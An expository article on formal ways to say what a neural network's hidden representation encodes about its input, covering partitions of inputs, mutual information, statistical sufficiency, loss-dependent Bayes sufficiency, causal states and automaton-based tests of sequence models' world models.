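# Formal criteria for what a hidden representation knows about its input

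## What does it mean to treat a representation as a partition of inputs?

A hidden representation is the internal state that a machine-learning model computes from an input on the way to its output. Researchers often say that a state "encodes" or "knows" that a sentence is in the past tense, that a picture contains a lion, or that a statement is false. Several branches of mathematics can make such claims precise. The simplest way is to check whether two inputs put the model in the same state. If they do, anything determined by the state alone is the same for both. Grouping together all inputs that produce the same state gives a partition of the inputs, and parts of statistics, information theory and the logic of knowledge are built on partitions of this kind.

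### Layers, states and probes

A neural network works in steps called layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers and puts out another, and the array that stands between two layers is a hidden state. In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, the model first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a column of numbers. Write s for the whole array before a layer and t for the array after it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

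s′ = s + Attention(s), then t = s′ + MLP(s′).

Attention moves information between columns, while the MLP, a small network, processes each column separately. "Representation" here means the state h(x) that the model computes from input x at a specified layer, either at one specified position or at all positions together.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a stated property from a representation, without changing the model under study. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used linear probes, which multiply the state by a matrix, add a constant and turn the result into class probabilities. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Unlike the partition, however, a probe's result depends on which probe is used. Sevetlidis (2026) points out in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised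 Learning* that when a probe succeeds, the property is accessible to that class of probes on that sample. When a probe fails, the property may be missing, but the probe may also be too weak, the data too few, or the training faulty.

### Blocks, and what they leave out

Two inputs x and x′ are equivalent under a representation h when h(x) = h(x′). A block is the set of all inputs that produce the same representation. Every input falls into exactly one block, so the blocks form a partition of the inputs. *On the Structure of Information* (Gottwald and Braun, 2024) treats every measurement this way, so someone who sees its value learns only which block the outcome lies in.

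Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, applies the same definition to the layers of ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network follows a different linear rule in each of many regions of its input space, and Beshkov shows that inputs can share a state in two ways. The rule for one region may map that region onto fewer dimensions, or the rules for two regions may map them to overlapping sets of states.

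One partition is finer than another, and the other is coarser, if each block of the first lies inside a block of the second. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) interprets fineness as a greater ability to distinguish between elements. The coarsest partition puts all inputs in a single block, which happens when the state is constant. The finest puts each input in its own block, which happens when the map h is injective, meaning that it sends different inputs to different states. Many pairs of partitions are incomparable, meaning that neither is finer than the other.

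Applying a one-to-one map φ (such as a rotation, a stretch, or encryption with a fixed key) to every state doesn't change the partition, because φ(h(x)) = φ(h(x′)) exactly when h(x) = h(x′). Conversely, if two representations have the same partition, matching their states block by block gives a one-to-one map between the two sets of states. The partition therefore contains no information about distances or directions.

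This appeals to Beshkov because it lets him count the holes in a cloud of data without first choosing a measure of distance. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, relied on a similar invariance when they treated a whole layer as one random variable, whatever its individual neurons do. They also noted that information measures alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one, because they ignore which inputs lie close together.

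A partition does not capture how easily a linear rule can use the information in a representation, and Alain and Bengio's own measurements illustrate this limitation. They attached linear probes along ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, and the probes' error rate fell almost steadily, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last of sixteen stages. Part of that fall comes from the method, because they kept the probes small by pooling each channel over the whole picture, which leaves very little to read at the input. Still, no new facts about the photograph enter after the first layer. The later layers rearrange what is already there into a form that a linear rule can use.

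### Three fair bits

Let the input be three independent fair coin tosses, written as bits a, b and c, so the eight inputs from 000 to 111 are equally likely. The XOR of two bits is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. A toy model computes h1 = (a, b, c), then h2 = (a, b XOR c) from h1, and then h3 = a from h2. A second model computes r = (b, c).

| Representation | Blocks |
|---|---|
| h1 = (a, b, c) | each of the eight inputs alone |
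| h2 = (a, b XOR c) | {000, 011}, {001, 010}, {100, 111}, {101, 110} |
| h3 = a | {000, 001, 010, 011}, {100, 101, 110, 111} |
| r = (b, c) | {000, 100}, {001, 101}, {010, 110}, {011, 111} |

The partition of h1 is finer than that of h2, which is finer than that of h3. The partitions of h2 and r are incomparable, although each has four blocks of two inputs, because h2 merges 000 with 011, which r keeps apart, and r merges 000 with 100, which h2 keeps apart.

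Someone who sees both states can intersect their blocks. The h2-block {000, 011} and the r-block {000, 100} share only 000, and every other pair of overlapping blocks also shares a single input, so h2 and r together determine the input. The partition into these intersections is called the coarsest common refinement.

A person who sees only h2 and a person who sees only r can both tell whether an input belongs to a set only if the set never cuts through a block of either partition. The smallest such set containing 000 must also contain 011, which is in the same h2 block, and 100 and 111, which share r blocks with those two. Since h2 already groups 100 with 111, the set is complete at {000, 011, 100, 111}, and the remaining four inputs form the other set. These two sets are the inputs with b XOR c equal to 0 and to 1, so b XOR c is all that h2 and r have in common. This construction is called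 the finest common coarsening, and Gottwald and Braun identify it with what the economist Robert Aumann called common knowledge. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) traces both the use of partitions to represent information and the common variable of two sources further back, to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

### Counting in bits

The partition records which inputs a state separates. To say how much it separates, one needs probabilities. The entropy of a random quantity X with probabilities p(x) is

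H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which measures the uncertainty about X in bits. A fair coin has one bit, and the three-bit input has three. The conditional entropy H(X | T) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone has seen T. Mutual information is the difference, and one can compute it from either side:

I(X; T) = H(X) − H(X | T) = H(T) − H(T | X).

Now let T = h(X), where h is deterministic. The input determines the state, so H(h(X) | X) = 0. The second form then gives I(X; h(X)) = H(h(X)). The information that the state carries about the input therefore equals the state's entropy, which depends only on the probabilities of the blocks.

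In the example, h1 keeps 3 bits and loses none, h2 keeps 2 and loses 1, and h3 keeps 1 and loses 2. The rival r also keeps 2 and loses 1, so it equals h2 by this count, yet neither can replace the other. Gottwald and Braun recall that Shannon had seen this difficulty. Entropy measures an amount of information, and two sources can produce the same amount without producing the same information.

Mutual information between two states also does not measure what they have in common as partitions, which is their finest common coarsening. The two measures happen to agree for h2 and r, since I(h2; r) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, the entropy of b XOR c. But they differ for a two-bit input that is equally likely to be 00, 01 or 11, when one person sees only the first bit and another sees only the second. The first person's partition joins 00 to 01 and the second's joins 01 to 11, so their finest common coarsening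 is a single block. The two people therefore have nothing in common in this sense, although the mutual information of the bits is about 0.25 bits. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) makes the general point that Shannon's common information is an element of the ordered structure of sources, while mutual information corresponds to no element of it.

The identity I(X; h(X)) = H(h(X)) also has the awkward consequence that, on a dataset of N distinct and equally likely inputs, the mutual information is log₂ N whenever no two inputs share a state, regardless of how good the network is. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) notes this for estimates that sort the state's numbers into very small bins. Transformer language models almost surely give different prompts different states, so their exact mutual information on such a dataset is the same at every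 layer.

### Why later states can only be coarser

Suppose a later state depends on the input only through an earlier one, so that h_late(x) = g(h_early(x)) for some function g. If h_early gives x and x′ the same state, h_late must too, so every early block lies inside a late block. Conversely, if the late partition is coarser, each early state corresponds to exactly one late state, and that assignment is the function g. The late partition is therefore coarser exactly when the late state can be computed from the early one. The information about the input, measured in bits, can only stay level or fall along the chain, as it does from 3 to 2 to 1 in the example. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote out for the layers of a network.

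The argument requires the later state to depend only on the earlier one. A transformer's full array of columns meets this condition, but a single column does not, because attention brings in information from other columns. Before the first layer, the column at the last position depends only on the last token and its position, but after several layers it may depend on the entire prompt. The partition at a fixed position can therefore become finer with depth.

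In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tracked what information remained at successive stages of three models that take both images and text. They showed each model an image and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. Linear probes on the hidden states predicted nearly every attribute of the scene almost perfectly, including the colours of background objects that the question never mentioned. The models then turn hidden states into logits, the scores assigned to candidate tokens. From the logits for "Yes" and "No" alone, probes could recover mainly things that affect the answer, such as noise in the image, and the reply itself carries a single bit.

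Two real numbers can take a different pair of values for every image in a dataset, so the two logits might still separate all the images in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The drop between hidden states and logits is therefore not quite a measure of how much coarser the partition becomes. Only the last step, from logits to a one-word answer, must merge images, because there are many images and only two possible answers.

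### Continuous inputs

Texts are finite strings of tokens, so there are countably many of them, and the probability of a block is the sum of the probabilities of its texts. With continuous inputs, a single point usually has probability zero, and a whole block may too. Probability theory therefore uses sigma-algebras. A sigma-algebra is a collection of sets of inputs that is closed under complements and countable unions. It can be interpreted as the yes-or-no questions about the input that one can answer from an observation. When a partition has countably many blocks, its sigma-algebra consists of all unions of blocks, so a finer partition of this kind has a larger sigma-algebra.

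A partition with uncountably many blocks can be finer than another even though the sigma-algebra generated by its blocks does not contain the other's. Lee (2017), in *Formalization of information*, discusses an example due to the probabilist Patrick Billingsley, in which a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One partition puts every number in its own block, and a coarser one splits the interval at one half. The smallest sigma-algebra containing all the blocks of the finer partition holds only countable sets and their complements, so it does not include the lower half of the interval. If that sigma-algebra described what a person knows, someone who saw the exact number could not say which half it lies in.

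The usual fix is to allow every measurable union of any number of blocks (a set is "measurable" if it has a probability). Lee proves that partitions and sigma-algebras then match one to one, provided that some countable list of events generates the sigma-algebra. The match can fail without that condition. For example, if one groups numbers between 0 and 1 that differ by multiples of a fixed irrational, wrapping round at 1, every measurable union of blocks has probability 0 or 1, and the sigma-algebra no longer reproduces the partition. This does not happen with hidden states because, as Gottwald and Braun note, the partitions that random variables generate are exactly the well-behaved ones. The bit count can still fail, however. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that in many deterministic networks I(X; h(X)) is infinite when the input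 is continuous.

### Two unknowns

So far the unknown has been the input itself, but often it is something else, such as whether a patient is ill or a statement is true. In Alain and Bengio's example, a photograph holds a great deal of information about its pixels but at most one bit about whether a lion is present.

Gottwald and Braun use a pair of coins to separate the two unknowns. Seeing one coin gives one bit about the world but no information about whether the two coins match. In the three-bit example, a state that held only b would carry one bit about the input and none about b XOR c. The same is true of a state that held only c, though b and c together determine b XOR c. To describe what an observation reveals about a chosen variable, Gottwald and Braun merge all observed values that lead to the same probabilities for that variable. If the variable is b XOR c, the four states of r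 reduce to two, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give 1.

The variable need not be a function of the input. Let y be a fact about the world that agrees with the bit a nine times in ten and is otherwise unrelated to the input. Then h1, h2 and h3 each carry about 0.53 bits about y, and r carries none, although r keeps twice as much of the input as h3. Even h1, which preserves the input perfectly, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about y, because the input does not fully determine y. Although h3 is a deterministic function of the input, it is a noisy observation of y. When y is 1, h3 is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Information theorists call a table of such probabilities a channel.

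## When does a representation keep everything that a task needs?

In the three-bit example, h3 keeps only the bit a, which matches the fact y nine times in ten, yet h3 is as good as the whole input for guessing y. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, named this property sufficiency. He wrote that the purpose of statistics is to reduce data by replacing a mass of observations with a few numbers that hold as much of the relevant information as possible. A statistic is any function of the data, so a representation is a statistic of its input. A statistic is sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about the unknown.

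Fisher's unknown is a parameter θ, a fixed number such as a coin's probability of landing heads. A statistic t is sufficient for θ if, given the value of t, the distribution of every other statistic does not depend on θ. Fisher called blocks "isostatistical regions", meaning regions of possible samples throughout which a chosen set of statistics keeps the same values.

### Four tosses of a coin

In the encyclopedia article *Sufficiency*, Hodges explains the idea with four independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. The number of heads sorts the 16 possible sequences into five blocks.

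| Number of heads | Sequences in the block | Probability of each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1 − p)⁴ |
| 1 | 4 | p(1 − p)³ |
| 2 | 6 | p²(1 − p)² |
| 3 | 4 | p³(1 − p) |
| 4 | 1 | p⁴ |

Suppose a statistician knows that there were two heads but not their order. All six sequences with two heads have the same probability, so each has a conditional probability of 1/6 whatever the value of p. The statistician would therefore learn nothing more about p by finding out which sequence occurred.

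Hodges adds an argument from Paul Halmos and Leonard Savage. The statistician can pick one of the six sequences at random and pretend that it was the real one. For every value of p, a sequence rebuilt in this way has the same distribution as the original, so any method that works on the full record works equally well on the rebuilt one. (Rebuilding is a case of garbling, which means processing an observation, possibly with added randomness, without access to the unknown.)

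Fisher saw that his definition was awkward to apply, because it compares a statistic with infinitely many others. A theorem that Jerzy Neyman proved in 1935, and that Halmos and Savage later generalised, removes this difficulty. A statistic t is sufficient exactly when the probability of a sample x splits into two factors,

P_θ(x) = g_θ(t(x)) · u(x),

where the first depends on x only through t(x) and the second does not involve θ. For the coin, g is p^t(1 − p)^(4−t), with t the number of heads, and u is 1.

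The proof is short when the samples are discrete. If the probability splits in this way, dividing the probability of x by the total probability of its block cancels g and leaves u(x) divided by the sum of u over the block, which does not involve θ. Conversely, the probability of x is the probability of its block times the probability of x within the block, and sufficiency means that the second factor does not depend on θ.

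### The coarsest sufficient partition

A sufficient statistic can still hold a lot of useless detail. The full sequence of tosses is sufficient, and so is the 11-block partition that merges the six two-heads sequences and leaves the other ten separate. The MIT lecture notes *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (2003) state more generally that a sufficient statistic stays sufficient when any other statistic is added to it.

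To find the simplest sufficient statistic, Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, identified each statistic with its partition of the set of samples, which they remarked is all that matters for many purposes. They called a sufficient statistic minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. One statistic is a function of another exactly when its partition is coarser, so the minimal sufficient statistic is the one with the coarsest partition.

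They also showed how to construct it. Two samples x and x′ go into the same block when the ratio P_θ(x)/P_θ(x′), called the likelihood ratio, is the same for every θ. For the coin, this ratio is p/(1 − p) raised to the number of heads in x minus the number in x′. It is the same for every p only when the two samples have the same number of heads, so the construction produces the five blocks in the table.

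The factorization shows that every sufficient partition is either equal to the constructed one or finer. If a sufficient statistic takes the same value on x and x′, then g cancels from the likelihood ratio and leaves u(x)/u(x′), which does not involve θ, so the construction also puts x and x′ in the same block. The constructed partition is itself sufficient, because we can choose one sample to represent each block and write each other sample's probability as the representative's probability times a factor that does not involve θ, which is the factorized form. With continuous data, sets of probability zero complicate the argument, but the lecture notes give a theorem by Raghu Raj Bahadur that a minimal sufficient statistic exists whenever all the distributions have densities with respect to a common measure.

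Which samples may share a block depends on the assumed family of distributions. If the data come from a normal distribution with known variance, the sample mean is sufficient for its centre. Fisher compared this with the Cauchy distribution, which is also symmetrical but has far heavier tails. The mean of 100 Cauchy observations has the same distribution as a single observation, so it estimates the centre no better. Lehmann and Scheffé found that for the Cauchy family two samples may share a block only if one is a reordering of the other.

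Hodges warns that a summary sufficient under one model may lose much of the information if that model is even slightly wrong. The summary also discards the evidence needed to test the model. For instance, one cannot tell from the number of heads whether the tosses influenced one another or whether p changed during the tosses.

### From parameters to predictions

A machine-learning model usually has to predict an outcome Y that varies from case to case, rather than estimate one fixed parameter. Shen and Dong (2025), in *A Graph Sufficiency Perspective for Neural Networks*, use the corresponding definition. A representation h is sufficient for Y if

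P(Y | h(X)) = P(Y | X)

with probability one. Equivalently, Y is independent of X given h(X), so someone who has the state gains nothing about Y by also seeing the input. In terms of blocks, two inputs may share a state only if they give the same probabilities for Y.

This is the likelihood-ratio rule again, with the value of Y in place of θ. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x)/P(y | x′) = [P(x | y)/P(x′ | y)] · [P(x′)/P(x)].

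If the first bracket is the same for every y, the left-hand side is too. The probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1 for both x and x′, so this constant ratio must be 1. In the three-bit example, h3 is minimal for y, while h1 and h2 are sufficient but finer than necessary. The state r = (b, c) is not sufficient, because it merges inputs that differ in a.

In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) worked out, for several settings, what a model's state should ideally contain to predict what comes next in a sequence. When the sequence consists of independent draws from one unknown distribution, the state should capture the sufficient statistics of the draws. Using probes, they found that transformers do encode such quantities.

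An injective representation is sufficient for every Y, as Shen and Dong note, because it maps no two inputs to the same state. Transformer language models almost surely give different prompts different states, so exact sufficiency holds at every layer for any target, even before training. Sufficiency alone therefore cannot show that a language model has learned anything. The coarsest sufficient partition is still useful because it describes what a task needs, and we can compare that with what a model keeps.

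### Relevance depends on the loss

Many tasks need less than the full probabilities of Y. Sevetlidis starts from a joint distribution of inputs and outcomes together with a loss ℓ(a, y), the cost of taking action a when the outcome is y. The action may be a class label, a number or a reported probability. For each input x there is an expected cost

L(a | x) = E[ℓ(a, Y) | X = x],

and an action that minimises it is Bayes-optimal for x. A representation h is Bayes-sufficient for this distribution and loss if some function c from states to actions makes c(h(x)) Bayes-optimal for x, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero.

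His factorization lemma restates this as a condition on decision rules. A representation h is Bayes-sufficient exactly when at least one optimal rule f* has the form f*(x) = c(h(x)). The lemma follows almost directly from the definition, but it lets us check sufficiency without comparing losses. Since h partitions the inputs into groups that share a representation, we can check whether some optimal rule gives the same output throughout each group.

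Now suppose each input has only one best action, a*(x). Grouping inputs by their best action gives a partition that Sevetlidis calls the Bayes quotient. His main theorem is that h is Bayes-sufficient exactly when its partition is at least as fine as the Bayes quotient, again ignoring inputs of probability zero. This follows almost directly from the lemma. Since a* is the only optimal rule, h is Bayes-sufficient exactly when a* is a function of the state, which means that each block of h lies inside a block of a*.

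Ties between optimal actions complicate this. If actions A and B are both optimal for one input and only A is optimal for another, a representation can merge the two inputs without harm, because the model can take action A in both cases. In general, each block must have an action that is optimal for all its inputs, or for almost all of them in the continuous case. There may then be no single coarsest partition. For example, if the optimal actions for three inputs are A alone, A or B, and B alone, the second input can share a block with either of the others, but all three cannot share one, so two different partitions are each as coarse as possible.

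Sevetlidis illustrates the effect of the loss with two inputs for which Y = 1 has probability 0.55 and 0.95. A representation can give both inputs the same state without affecting the choice of the likelier class, which is 1 for both. But sharing a state increases the expected log loss, where the loss is −ln q if the model gave probability q to the outcome that occurred. If the two inputs are equally common and share a state, the best single prediction is 0.75, with an average loss of 0.562. Predicting 0.55 and 0.95 separately lowers the average loss to 0.443.

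| Loss | Cost | What the state must determine | May 0.55 and 0.95 share a block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 for a wrong class, 0 for the right one | the most probable class | yes |
| Squared | squared distance between the guess and Y | the mean of Y given the input | no |
| Brier, two classes | squared distance between the reported probability and the outcome (0 or 1) | the probability of class 1 | no |
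| Log | minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual class | the probabilities of all classes | no |

For squared loss, the expected loss of a guess is its squared distance from the conditional mean plus a variance that does not depend on the guess, so only the mean matters. For log loss, the expected loss is the entropy of the true probabilities plus a penalty that is zero only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

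Two inputs can sometimes share a state under squared loss but not under zero-one loss, and the reverse can also happen. As an example of the first case, let Y take the values 0, 1 and 3. Suppose one input gives 0 with probability 2/3 and 3 with probability 1/3, while another always gives 1. The mean of Y is 1 for both inputs, so they can share a state under squared loss. The most probable value is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, so they cannot share a state under zero-one loss.

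Log loss is the most demanding of the four. The expected loss of any action depends on the input only through the probabilities of Y, so a state that determines those probabilities supports the best decision under every loss on the same Y. With finitely many classes, Bayes sufficiency for log loss is therefore equivalent to the earlier condition that Y is independent of X given h(X).

### Sufficient but not minimal

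A representation is Bayes-minimal if its partition equals the Bayes quotient. Good predictions require only sufficiency, and the loss does not penalise a representation for keeping more. Sevetlidis built a small problem to separate the two properties. A sign S is −1 or +1, a level T runs from 1 to 5, and all ten combinations are equally likely. When S is +1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on T. When S is −1, it is 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05. The more likely class depends only on S, but all ten probabilities differ.

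He compared three states. S alone has two blocks, S and T together have ten, and adding an irrelevant variable with seven values gives 70. All three allow the same lowest error rate, 25%, but the lowest possible log loss is 0.5623 for S alone and 0.5038 for the other two. S is therefore minimal for classification but not sufficient for log loss, while S and T together are minimal for log loss and finer than classification needs. Irrelevant detail does not raise the lowest possible log loss, but it can make a predictor harder to train. With 10,000 training examples, the predictor that used 70 blocks had a log loss of 0.5073, against 0.5043 for the one that used ten, because it had more probabilities to estimate from the same data.

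Sevetlidis then trained neural networks on continuous inputs that contained a strong trace of S, weaker traces of T, and noise. Some networks learned to predict the more likely class and others the probability that Y = 1, and each had either a narrow or a wide final representation. He froze the networks, trained probes on their states, and averaged the probes' accuracies over 30 runs. Guessing would be right half the time for S, a fifth of the time for T, and a tenth of the time for the pair.

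| Network | S | T | S and T together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on class, narrow | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| Trained on class, wide | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.373 |
| Trained on probability, narrow | 0.999 | 0.276 | 0.477 |
| Trained on probability, wide | 1.000 | 0.476 | 0.576 |
| Random weights, wide | 0.860 | 0.347 | 0.317 |

The narrow network trained on class comes close to the minimal representation, since the probes recovered S perfectly and T no better than by chance. Widening the network made T partly recoverable, although its target did not require T. The figures for the networks trained on probability are harder to interpret because noise may make T impossible to recover perfectly even from the input. The figure of 0.576 therefore does not show how far the state falls short of sufficiency.

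In the third row, the probe fails to recover information that the state contains. A correct guess of the pair is also a correct guess of T, so T can be guessed from this state with at least 47.7% accuracy. Yet the probe that Sevetlidis trained directly on T reached only 27.6%. A likely reason is the way the state arranges inputs. If it orders them by the probability of Y = 1, then T falls from 5 to 1 along the lower half of the scale and rises from 1 to 5 along the upper half. A simple probe can identify a single position on that scale more easily than it can group the two positions that share a value of T.

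His last experiment used photographs of living things from iNaturalist, where each species belongs to a genus and each genus to a family. He used 40 families, 106 genera and 277 species, with 30 training photographs for each species. Every trained network started from ResNet-18, an image model that others had trained on a general collection of photographs. He trained the networks further on families, genera or species, with 64 numbers in the narrow representations and 512 in the wide ones. Linear probes gave these accuracies, averaged over five runs.

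| Network | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.746 | 0.624 | 0.462 |
| Trained on family, narrow | 0.823 | 0.517 | 0.315 |
| Trained on family, wide | 0.789 | 0.618 | 0.429 |
| Trained on genus, wide | 0.772 | 0.699 | 0.491 |
| Trained on species, narrow | 0.769 | 0.666 | 0.515 |
| Trained on species, wide | 0.781 | 0.677 | 0.542 |

At the same narrow width, probes identified the species in 31.5% of photographs after training on families and in 51.5% after training on species. A person who knew each photograph's family, and always named the same species for that family, would be right for 40 of the 277 species, or 14% of the time. Probes on the narrow family network did better than that, so the network kept distinctions within families even though its training target did not include species. Much of this detail probably came from the original image model,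 since probes on that model identified the species in 46.2% of photographs, and training on families lowered that figure.

The Bayes quotient of real photographs is unknown, so the iNaturalist study can only be an analogy to the theory. The drop to 31.5% also does not show that the network merged photographs of different species into one state.

Hidden states that seem to have merged can still differ. In well-trained classifiers, the last-layer states of training examples with the same label gather almost at a single point, a pattern known as neural collapse. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, into five and trained a network on the merged labels until it converged. They then clustered the network's states without using any labels and recovered the original ten classes from the small variation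 that remained, so the states, though sufficient for the five labels, were far from minimal.

### Why wide layers keep so much

In both of Sevetlidis's experiments, the wider networks kept more information that was not needed for their targets. Shen and Dong give conditions under which a layer keeps everything as its width grows without limit. They treat each neuron as a comparison between the input x and an anchor point α, the neuron's list of weights. An ordinary layer compares x and α by taking their inner product, then adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function such as ReLU.

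The basic theorem assumes that the inputs fill a bounded, closed set and that the anchors become dense in it, so that every possible input eventually has an anchor arbitrarily close to it. The comparison must vary continuously with the anchor, and any two different inputs must give different results when compared with some anchor in the set. Then the layer becomes injective in the limit, and the probabilities of Y given the layer's output converge to those given the input.

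This holds because if one anchor separates two inputs, then by continuity so do all anchors close to it, and a dense collection must include one of these. Inner products meet the separation condition because if no anchor in the set separated x from x′, then x − x′ would be orthogonal to every point of the set, including x and x′, and hence to itself, which is possible only if x = x′.

Shen and Dong extend the result to ReLU activations and to any fixed number of layers whose widths all grow. As stated, the ReLU version allows any biases, but it needs biases that leave enough neurons active. If every bias is negative enough, all the neurons output zero on a bounded set of inputs, and the layer loses all information about them. To cover training, they assume that each gradient step moves the anchors by a continuous one-to-one map, which they concede is hard to guarantee in general. They also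 assume that the initial anchors follow the same distribution as the data, although networks commonly start from random weights that don't depend on the data.

A ReLU layer can be injective without being infinitely wide. Two ReLU neurons with opposite weights and no bias output max(0, z) and max(0, −z), where z is the first neuron's weighted sum of the inputs. Subtracting the second output from the first gives z. A ReLU layer with 2d suitably chosen neurons is therefore enough to preserve all the information in an input of d numbers.

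A layer that is sufficient because it is injective is rarely minimal. Shen and Dong's other condition for sufficiency allows a layer to merge inputs. Suppose the inputs fall into m regions and the probabilities of Y are constant within each region. Any layer that keeps the regions apart is then sufficient, even if it maps a whole region to a single state. If the probabilities vary within a region, but never by more than ε in total, merging each region raises the lowest achievable classification error by at most ε. Shen and Dong argue that m ReLU neurons are enough to keep the regions apart if the regions are convex. Their argument is about whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them.

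## Which texts should a model that predicts text treat as the same?

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its input is the text so far, or prefix, and the outcome Y from the last section is now the text still to come. Two prefixes may share a state only if they give the same probabilities for Y. Many prefixes can share a state if Y is only the next token, but fewer can if Y is everything that follows.

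### Causal states

The partition for the whole future comes from physics. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) study random sequences of symbols whose statistics stay the same over time. They put two pasts in the same block when every possible future has the same probability after both, and they call these blocks causal states. "Causal" here means only that certain states regularly follow others. The idea is older than their proofs, and *What Is a Macrostate?* traces it partly to a 1989 paper by Crutchfield and Young.

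One can reach this partition by lengthening the horizon. With a horizon of one symbol, each block holds all pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Extending the horizon to two symbols, then three and so on, can split blocks but never join them. The causal states are the blocks that result in the limit.

The causal states are a minimal sufficient statistic of the past. They are sufficient for predicting the future by construction. They are minimal because, if a partition predicts futures of every length as well as the full past does, each of its blocks must lie inside a single causal state, apart from pasts with total probability zero. If a block contained pasts from two causal states, its forecast would be a mixture of two different distributions. A mixture has a higher entropy than its parts have on average, so at some horizon the forecast would be more uncertain than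 one based on the full past.

The proof depends on predicting futures of all lengths. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that if two pasts differ only in what they imply beyond the next L symbols, a model that merges them into one state is simpler and predicts those L symbols just as well.

### Five positions on a line

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with a small test problem. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. Each symbol is a move left (L), a move right (R) or a stay (S). The walker can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5, and it picks among the allowed moves with equal probability.

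| Position | A prefix that leads there | Allowed next moves | May LL follow? | May RR follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | R, S | no | yes |
| 2 | R | L, R, S | no | yes |
| 3 | RR | L, R, S | yes | yes |
| 4 | RRR | L, R, S | yes | no |
| 5 | RRRR | L, S | yes | no |

The prefixes R and RR allow the same next moves, but LL can follow RR but not R. Predicting only the next move takes three blocks, since positions 2, 3 and 4 can share one. Predicting two moves ahead takes five blocks, one for each position, and predicting further ahead takes no more. R and RRL both lead to position 2, so they belong in the same block however far ahead the model predicts.

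The line is a finite automaton, a device with finitely many states in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Two prefixes belong to the same Myhill-Nerode class when exactly the same continuations are allowed after both. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a finite automaton can recognise a set of strings only if the number of classes is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class. The classes don't depend on probabilities, so two prefixes that allow the same continuations with different probabilities are in one Myhill-Nerode class but two causal states. On the line, the classes and the causal states group prefixes in the same way.

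A predictor that keeps only the three-block state cannot always update it. Suppose it has recorded that all moves are allowed, and then the walker moves left. The walker may now be at position 1, where L is forbidden, or at 2 or 3, where it is allowed, and the predictor cannot tell which from its record. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states do not have this problem, because the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state. A predictor that carries forward only a state, and must predict one symbol at a time indefinitely, therefore needs the partition for the whole future.

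### Testing whether a model merges and separates prefixes

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned the Myhill-Nerode classes into a test for sequence models. A common earlier test checked whether a model's top prediction was a legal next move. They prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if it allows exactly the legal next symbols after every prefix, but a model that is nearly right can still be far from recovering it. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move for more than 99% of boards, even though it ignores the moves already played.

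To address this, they look at longer continuations. For two prefixes that lead to different states, the boundary is the set of shortest continuations that are allowed after the first but not after the second. For example, LL is in the boundary between RR and R. Finding a model's boundary requires a rule for which continuations it accepts. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every token in it a probability above 1%. They then defined two metrics.

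- **Compression** takes two prefixes that lead to the same state. The true boundary is empty, so the pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both and 0 if it does not.
- **Distinction** takes two prefixes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first prefix and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really is allowed after the first and forbidden after the second.

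They applied the metrics to taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The true state consists of the current intersection and the destination. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths ("noisy" routes), and a third on random walks. The largest models had 1.5 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained linear probes to predict the current intersection from the last layer.

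| Training data | Legal next move | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model separated states almost perfectly but merged only half of the pairs it should have merged. Its compression score was 100% with single-token continuations, so the failure appeared only with longer ones.

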